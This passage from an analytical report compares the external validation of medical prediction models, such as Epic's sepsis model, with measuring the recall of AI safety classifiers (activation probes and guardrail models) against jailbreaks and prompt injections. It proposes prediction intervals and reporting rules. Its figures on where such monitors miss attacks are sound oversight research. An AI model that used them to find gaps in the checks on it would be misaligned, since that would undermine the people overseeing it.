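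The brain-injury review by Retel Helmrich and colleagues found a similar pattern. However, the 8% gain it reported for low-risk models comes from only four models, developed in two studies. One family of these models, IMPACT, accounts for more than half of the review's 245 tests, so the 8% reflects IMPACT's performance as much as the effect of good methods in general.

The difference is in the same direction in both comparisons, but they are based on 24 good models, and the teams that follow the checklist may also have larger and more varied datasets. Because 95% of models fail the checklist, it is also little help in choosing between them. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison...*, found a high risk of bias in all three heart-risk models that British, European and American guidelines recommend.

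The individual questions are more useful than the overall grade. In the brain-injury review, every high rating came from flaws in the statistical analysis: too few patients with the outcome, poor handling of missing data, or no proper internal validation. The review's minimum was ten such patients for each parameter the developers tried, including parameters they dropped.

### The Epic sepsis model

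Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a large test.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC at Michigan was 0.63, so the model lost between 50% and 61% of its above-chance performance. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reported at the time that the model also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

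Some of the gap arose because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already suspected an infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that later tests elsewhere gave results from 0.47 to 0.83.

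Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits. This time the results matched or exceeded most of the developer's figures, which ran from 0.83 to 0.86:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that gives 60% recall | False positive rate there | Share of alarms that are right |
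|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four health systems, so the new one is an improvement. But the same score still doesn't mean the same thing at every health system. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. All four health systems had tuned the model beforehand, so the study didn't measure how it performs without tuning.

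The result also depends on what counts as a case. In the table, each hospital visit is one case. When Wong and colleagues instead counted each of the model's 15-minute predictions as a case, Emory's AUROC was 0.76 rather than 0.90. A company that compares a per-message score with a per-conversation score could mistake a difference like this for shrinkage.

The definition of sepsis matters nearly as much. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, using three standard definitions. For the same patients and predictions, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

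### Why no model is ever simply validated

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that passing one external test before use cannot establish that a model is valid, for three reasons.

Patients differ between places, even under the same entry rules. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 hospitals, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Every model ranked patients by risk more accurately at the specialist centres.

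Measurements differ too. One model for spotting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. This fell to 0.67 when its developers compared patients of similar age, weight and medical history, and to 0.52 when they also matched the scanner and other details of how the hospital had handled the case. Like the pneumonia model that recognised hospitals, this one had relied mostly on information other than signs of the disease or injury itself.

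Finally, patients and measurements change over time. Between 2001 and 2011, deaths after heart surgery in Britain and Ireland fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average risk predicted by EuroSCORE rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By the end, it was predicting nearly three times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so checking only AUROC would have missed the problem. A useful model can also become less accurate because doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent the deaths it predicted.

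Van Calster and colleagues also object to the common practice of calling a model validated if the confidence interval of the new AUROC includes the old one. Small studies have wide intervals, so a model can pass more easily when there is less evidence. When journals require one external test, authors may be tempted to report whichever setting gave a good result.

The researchers accept that good results in dozens of recent and varied settings would be important and reassuring, though they would not guarantee that a model will work in the next setting. They recommend testing a model in many places, measuring how much the results vary, checking it locally before use and continuing to check it afterwards.

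### A range for the next setting

A prediction interval turns that variation into a forecast. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average result over many settings. A prediction interval shows where the result in one new setting is likely to fall, which is what someone about to use a model needs to know. With results from $k$ settings, the usual 95% version is

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2} \sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

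where $\hat\mu$ is the average result, SE is the standard error of that average, and $\hat\tau$ is the estimated standard deviation of the true results between settings, with chance variation within each setting taken out. The multiplier $t_{k-2}$ comes from Student's t distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom. For AUROC, researchers usually do the calculation in log odds and convert back at the end, so that the interval can't go above 1.

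Suppose a classifier has an average AUROC of 0.90 over eight settings, with $\hat\tau = 0.5$ and SE = 0.2 in log odds. The log odds of 0.90 are 2.20 and the multiplier is 2.45, so the interval is

$$2.20 \pm 2.45 \times \sqrt{0.25 + 0.04} = 0.88 \text{ to } 3.52$$

which converts to AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.97. The confidence interval for the average is only 0.85 to 0.94. With 100 settings and the same variation between them, the confidence interval would narrow to 0.89 to 0.91, but the prediction interval would still run from 0.77 to 0.96. More settings make the average more certain without making the settings more alike.

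With very few settings, the interval is almost useless because the estimate of $\tau$ is poor. The multiplier is 2.3 with ten settings, 3.2 with five and 12.7 with three.

de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, calculated prediction intervals for eight models that estimate the risk of dying from covid-19 in hospital. Their data covered about 47,000 patients in 18 countries. The best model, a British score called 4C, had a pooled AUROC of 0.80. The confidence interval was 0.75 to 0.84 and the prediction interval 0.72 to 0.86. At the bottom of that range, the score would have lost more than a quarter of its average advantage over guessing. The second-best model averaged 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87.

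These ranges are much wider than the 0.75 to 0.77 that another covid-19 model scored across nine regions of the UK. Those regions share a health service and record-keeping methods, so testing the model on one held-out region at a time couldn't show how well it would do in Mexico or Iran.

The number of deaths was far less predictable than the ranking. On average, 29% fewer patients died than 4C predicted, but the prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.21 to 2.39 times the predicted number. A third model's average was close, with 4% fewer deaths than predicted, but only because its errors in different places cancelled out. Its prediction interval ran from 0.21 to 4.28 times the predicted number.

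### How far the analogy holds

Medical models use a few facts, such as a patient's age, that mean much the same everywhere. Damen and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, counted the predictors in 363 models of heart-disease risk and found smoking in 90% of them and age in 88%. A probe, by contrast, reads thousands of activation values whose meaning depends on one version of one language model, and a guardrail model responds to wording that varies from one group of users to the next. For these reasons, safety classifiers should lose more performance on new data than medical models do.

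The results so far fit that expectation. Fomin's attack probes lost 16% to 34% of their above-chance performance on held-out datasets, and the deception probes that Goyal and colleagues tested lost 65% on new kinds of lie. Medical models lost a median of 17% on distantly related patients, and only a quarter of those tests showed a loss of more than 42%. But researchers often choose difficult changes when they test probes, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference.

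Safety classifiers also start from much higher scores than medical models. Half of the cardiovascular models had an original AUROC between 0.73 and 0.82. Losing 9% of the AUROC above 0.5 takes a model from 0.77 to about 0.75, which hardly changes the number of wrongly ordered pairs. The same percentage loss takes a probe from 0.99 to about 0.95 and makes wrongly ordered pairs more than five times as common. Few of the medical models scored close to 1, so their results can't establish whether the same percentages apply to classifiers that do.

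Differences in the mix of patients complicate the comparison in both fields. In the Mass General Brigham data, Epic's second version had an AUROC of 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients whom the emergency department admitted. Most visits ended without admission, and those patients were easy to rank because hardly any had sepsis. The British heart-risk model QRISK3 had an AUROC of 0.858 for men in its developers' test. Kastrati and colleagues tested three models on volunteers in UK Biobank, and none exceeded 0.70 for men. The volunteers were mostly between 40 and 69, a much narrower age range than QRISK3 covers, and age is one of its strongest predictors.

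A safety test made up of bomb-making requests and cake recipes has a very wide case mix. If borderline chemistry questions replace the recipes, the AUROC will fall even though the classifier is the same. Ordinary traffic can raise the AUROC, because most of it is so plainly harmless that nearly any classifier ranks it correctly. The AUROC could therefore stay the same in live use even if the classifier has got worse at difficult cases. The model-based C-statistic could correct for differences in case mix, but only if the classifier's scores are meaningful as probabilities, and many probes' scores aren't.

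The medical figures also don't account for people trying to defeat the model, so anyone applying them to a filter against misuse has to estimate the effect of adaptive attacks separately.

Published medical tests are also a selected sample. Tests in the same paper as the model had results 9.8 points better than tests by unconnected authors. After adjustment for relatedness and other factors, the difference shrank to 5.5 points, which could be due to chance. Developers may hold back bad results, and outsiders may prefer to test models they distrust, so the direction of the overall bias isn't obvious. Independent testing doesn't remove all selection. Gulati and colleagues could test only 15% of the models they considered, mainly because the trials had not recorded the variables that the other models needed.

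## Setting and reporting a discount

Averages from medicine are a fallback for developers who know nothing about how their own classifier handles new data. Most know something, because they have tested it on at least one source outside its training set. This procedure turns such results into a discount for a probe or a guardrail model:

1. Name the population that the classifier will screen and the decision that depends on its score.
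2. Start from the most external score available.
3. Subtract only the causes of shrinkage that this score doesn't already include.
4. Convert rates such as recall to log odds before averaging them or subtracting from them.
5. Calculate a centre and a prediction interval.
6. Base the decision on the unfavourable end of the interval.
7. Revise the figures as deployment data arrive.

(Capability scores need separate upward and downward adjustments instead.)

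The first step is to specify the population, because a classifier's recall varies with the data it is run on. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. Its false positive rate was about the same on both, at 9% and 10%. A single discount on the 85% would therefore not suit both a chatbot and an agent.

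The decision matters because it limits how many false alarms are acceptable. Fomin's Llama probe caught 79% of password-extraction attempts when it flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. At higher thresholds, it caught 54% when it flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts and 11.5% when it flagged 0.4%. A developer who measures recall before setting the false-alarm limit will have to measure it again.

Steps 2 and 3 prevent double counting. Anyone who starts from the same probe's AUC of 0.912 on held-out datasets shouldn't also subtract a typical loss on new sources, because the score already includes such a loss. They might still need to subtract something for the luck of choosing a design by its held-out score, or for the effect of a later update to the host model. Fomin used the Llama model's final layer by default, even though another layer was half a point more accurate on held-out data, so the Llama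 result needs no correction for choosing the best layer.

Log odds are useful in step 4 because a percentage point is a bigger change near 100%. On that scale, a fall in recall from 98% to 96% is about as large as one from 50% to 33%, since each roughly doubles the odds of a miss. If a classifier caught everything or nothing, adding half a case to both the hits and the misses keeps the log odds finite.

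### Six held-out datasets

Six of the datasets that Fomin held out one at a time contain only harmful prompts, so the probe's accuracy on each is its recall:

| Dataset | Prompts | Recall | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 90.8% | 2.29 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 42.8% | −0.29 |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 98.9% | 4.50 |
| LLMail | 9,998 | 71.4% | 0.91 |
| Mosscap | 10,114 | 79.4% | 1.35 |
| Yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 55.8% | 0.23 |

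The log odds have a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 1.72. The mean converts back to a recall of 82%, which is the centre. For a seventh dataset, the 95% prediction interval is

$$1.50 \pm 2.57 \times 1.72 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{6}} = -3.28 \text{ to } 6.28$$

or a recall of about 4% to 99.8%. The multiplier 2.57 comes from Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. (The formula used earlier for medical models first removes chance variation within each setting. Here that variation makes up less than 1% of the total, so the simpler version is adequate. Using four degrees of freedom, as that formula does, would widen the interval to between 2.5% and 99.9%.)

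If the developer had reported a recall of 95% from cross-validation, the discount would be 13 points at the centre and 91 points at the unfavourable end.

This interval is so wide that it excludes almost nothing, but it fairly describes a probe whose recall ranged from 43% to 99% on six datasets. By the same calculation, recall on a seventh dataset has an even chance of falling between 54% and 95%, a 23% chance of being below 50%, and a 10% chance of being below 22%. A company that can easily reverse its decision might plan for 22% recall. If a miss could contribute to a catastrophe, the company should plan for 4%, which in practice means not relying on the probe alone.

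For false alarms, the upper end of the interval is the unfavourable one. On the five datasets with only harmless content, the probe's false positive rate ranged from 0.4% to 17.4%. The same method gives a centre of 3.6% and an interval from 0.04% to 78%. Reporting only the centres, 82% and 3.6%, would make the probe look fairly dependable.

The centre also depends on the scale. It is 82% on the log-odds scale, while the plain average of the six recalls is 73%, and the probe caught 75% of all 23,120 prompts. The log-odds centre is higher because InjecAgent's 98.9% is so far from the other recalls on that scale. The 82% is a forecast for a typical dataset, with half of new datasets expected to fall above it and half below. The 73% is a better forecast of the average recall over many new datasets.

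### What would narrow the interval

The table shows how the result changes with different evidence:

| Evidence | Centre | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The six datasets | 82% | 4% to 99.8% |
| Without InjecAgent | 71% | 11% to 98% |
| Without InjecAgent and LLMail | 71% | 4% to 99% |
| 20 datasets with the same mean and spread | 82% | 10% to 99.4% |
| 100 datasets with the same mean and spread | 82% | 13% to 99.3% |
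| The six, with prior evidence of a smaller spread | 82% | 19% to 99% |
| The six, plus 20 harmful prompts from live use, 12 of them caught | 61% | 40% to 79% |

More datasets help at first because they give a better estimate of the spread. But the low end of the interval would never rise above about 13% as long as the datasets differed this much. To narrow the interval further, the developer needs data that more closely resemble the traffic, or a classifier whose recall varies less.

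Prior evidence can help if it comes from similar classifiers. Suppose earlier studies had found a standard deviation of about 1 between datasets, and the developer gives that finding as much weight as ten extra datasets. The combined variance is

$$\frac{5 \times 1.72^2 + 10 \times 1^2}{5 + 10} = 1.65$$

which is a standard deviation of 1.29. The low end then rises from 4% to 19%. But the closest available evidence doesn't support a value of 1. Fomin repeated the test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and at its final layer the standard deviation was 1.61. Individual recalls changed a great deal, with InjecAgent falling to 64.8% and Mosscap rising to 94.6%, yet the centre was 83% and the interval 5% to 99.8%. Because both tests used the same datasets, the second is only weak confirmation of the spread. It does suggest that a larger host model wouldn't make the probe's recall more predictable.

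The interval is also sensitive to a single extreme result. If the probe had caught 99.9% of InjecAgent's attacks instead of 98.9%, the low end would have dropped from 4% to 0.5%, because a better result on the easiest dataset increases the spread. A developer should repeat the calculation without the most extreme dataset and report both versions.

All of these calculations treat the datasets as a random sample of the attacks that the classifier will receive, but Fomin chose public datasets to cover several families of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench contain the same kind of request, so there may be fewer than six independent results. A company whose chatbot handles neither tools nor email might reasonably leave out InjecAgent and LLMail, but the low end would still be about 4%. The four remaining datasets vary less, but four datasets give a poorer estimate of the spread.

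A month of traffic also differs from a dataset because it usually mixes attacks from many sources. If a company's harmful traffic were an even mixture of ten kinds, each as variable as these datasets, good and bad results would partly cancel out, and the low end of the interval would be about 45%, by a rough calculation on the plain percentage scale. If one group of users sent most of the attacks, the interval for a single dataset would be more realistic.

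Local data narrow the interval fastest. In the table's last row, reviewers have labelled 20 harmful prompts from live use and found that the classifier caught 12. Combining this result with the six-dataset forecast, each weighted by its precision, gives an interval of 40% to 79%. The 20 prompts alone would give 39% to 78%, so the public datasets have almost no influence once local data exist. Obtaining 20 prompts that fairly represent both the misses and the hits is hard, and requires the stratified labelling described earlier.

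False alarms are easier to track. Shire and Kim divide the false positive rate in use by the target rate, so a value of 1 means the threshold still works as intended. A company could publish this ratio after every model update.

### Three policies for many classifiers

A regulator, or a company with dozens of classifiers, may want one rule for all of them. The simplest is a flat discount. It takes no extra work to apply, and the rule-maker can set it before anyone has seen a score, so developers can't argue it down case by case.

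Fomin's results show that a flat discount can fit individual datasets badly. On the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was on average 14 points lower when the probe was trained without data from the same source. Subtracting 14 points from every score would have been too little for four of the datasets and too much for the other two. A 14-point drop also matters far more when the score is near 100%, since a fall in recall from 99% to 85% multiplies the number of misses by 15. A flat discount also penalises careful testing, because a developer who scored 80% on new data loses as much as one who scored 80% on familiar data.

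A graded discount grows as the new data become less similar to the development data. Medical models lost the most performance on distantly related patients, which supports this approach. But similarity is hard to judge. Fomin found that AdvBench and HarmBench lie close together in the model's activations, yet the probe's recall was more than twice as high on one as on the other. Recall on LLMail even rose by about 10 points when Fomin also removed the other injection datasets from training. Fomin concludes that format, style and structure matter as well as the kind of attack.

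Software might grade similarity better than people do. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses a second model to predict whether each of a guardrail's decisions is right, based on examples from other datasets. The three versions that learned from examples in their prompt were right 10 to 26 percentage points more often than a rule that trusts every decision. Two of the three versions beat that rule on 11 of 13 unseen datasets. The gains were smaller for stronger guardrails, which companies are more likely to use. Whoever grades the similarity should do it before seeing the scores, because a developer has an interest in calling the new data familiar.

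The strictest policy is to publish no number without external validation. Internal scores can be so uninformative that discounting them is pointless. For example, among Fomin's four main probes, the Llama probe had the lowest AUC in cross-validation but the second-highest on held-out datasets. The policy also gives developers a reason to collect better data.

However, somebody still has to decide whether to use the classifier. Without a published number, they may rely on a salesperson's figure or assume there is no problem. A developer could also satisfy the rule with one easy external test.

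Anyone setting a flat or graded discount also has to allow for selective publication. Researchers are more likely to write a paper that finds a large loss, because it is more interesting than one that finds none. Suppose half of all classifiers lose 5 points on new data and half lose 25, and the large losses are three times as likely to be published. The published average would be 20 points, but the true average would be 15. Developers reporting on their own products have an incentive to report small losses instead. Published losses may also be too small, since the Tufts group found larger ones in its own tests of heart-disease models. The best remedy is to choose the test and the list of classifiers in advance and publish every result.

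On balance, the best policy is to require an external test for any figure that a developer publishes or uses to justify relying on a safeguard. Until that test has been run, a graded discount with a wide interval is reasonable for planning. A flat discount is suitable only for low-stakes decisions that are easy to reverse.

No statistical discount is valid against attackers who adapt. They choose the cases that a classifier gets wrong, so past averages do not bound future losses. Developers can instead report how hard testers tried to defeat the safeguards and what they achieved. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that one outside team spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak.

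### What to report

Medical researchers have an agreed list of what a study of a prediction model should disclose. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 main items after two rounds of surveys and a meeting of experts. The list covers both regression and machine learning. It sets a minimum for reporting and doesn't grade quality, so a study can satisfy every item and still describe a poor model. These items carry over most directly to safety classifiers:

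| TRIPOD+AI item | What the developer of a safety classifier would report |
|---|---|
| Population and purpose (3b) | Whose traffic the classifier screens and what happens after an alarm |
| Data sources (5a) | Where the training and test prompts came from, and how well they represent the traffic |
| Outcome (8a) | The definition of harm and how labellers applied it |
| Sample size (10, 21) | The number of harmful and harmless prompts in each test, and of independent families |
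| Variation between settings (12d, 23b) | The result for every source, with a prediction interval |
| Thresholds (15) | The alarm threshold and the data used to choose it |
| Development and test data (16) | Every known difference between them |
| Performance (23a) | Recall and false positive rate, each with a confidence interval |
| Updating (12f, 24) | Changes to the classifier or threshold, and performance afterwards |

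For safety tools, developers should also report how many variants they compared on the test set, which version of the host model they used, and how much effort testers put into attacks. They should publish any instructions that the classifier receives. Fomin gave the same Llama model four different sets of instructions for judging prompts, and it caught between 11% and 93% of hidden injections, with false positive rates from 0.5% to 18.9%.

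Three documents from September 2026 meet different parts of this standard. They describe different tools, so the table compares what they disclose and not how well the tools work:

| | Anthropic, cyber classifiers | OpenAI, fixed jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra | *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a guardrail paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Harmful examples that the safeguards flag | Attacks that the model refuses with production safeguards off | Wrong decisions by the guardrail |
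| Number of cases | Not stated in the text | Not stated in the text | 238 harmless, 369 harmful |
| Uncertainty | No interval in the text | 95% confidence intervals | Readers can calculate it from the counts |
| Relation to training data | Not stated for the recall test | Half the prompts come from an attacker not used in training | Benchmarks from the same domain |

Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's classifiers as having "fully saturated" its recall test, meaning the test can no longer show improvement. Readers can't tell how much this result means without the number of examples. Even if the classifiers caught every example, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3% with 100 examples, or 0.03% with 10,000. Anthropic used a stronger design to measure false alarms. It sampled real cyber-related traffic and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Its test of requests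 to find software flaws used traffic selected by its monitoring probes, so the sample excludes requests the probes missed.

Anthropic does give margins of error for the underlying model. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, plus or minus 0.73 points. But those tests left out the production classifiers, so readers can't use them to estimate how many harmful requests would get past the whole system.

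OpenAI built its conversation tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Its jailbreak prompts came from attackers trying to defeat past GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score lower. Some of Astra's lead over them therefore reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts. Using a held-out attacker for half of the prompts is good practice, and separate scores for the two halves would measure shrinkage directly.

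Counts let readers work out how uncertain a reported rate is. *COGNIT-Guard*'s false positive rate of 0.42% is one error in 238 harmless prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 2.3%. Even if real traffic resembled the benchmark, a million harmless conversations could produce anywhere from about 100 to 23,000 false alarms. The earlier *Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2025) on the gpt-oss-safeguard models gives only accuracy and F1 scores for classification. It describes one small difference as not statistically significant but omits the intervals and sample sizes that readers would need to check this.

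Reports of updates need the same detail. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a revision cut biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's testing. To judge whether the safeguard improved, readers also need recall before and after the revision, because raising the alarm threshold would also reduce switches. OpenAI keeps a dated log of corrections and additions at the top of the Astra card. A similar log would be a good place to publish each new estimate of recall and false positives, with the number of cases used.
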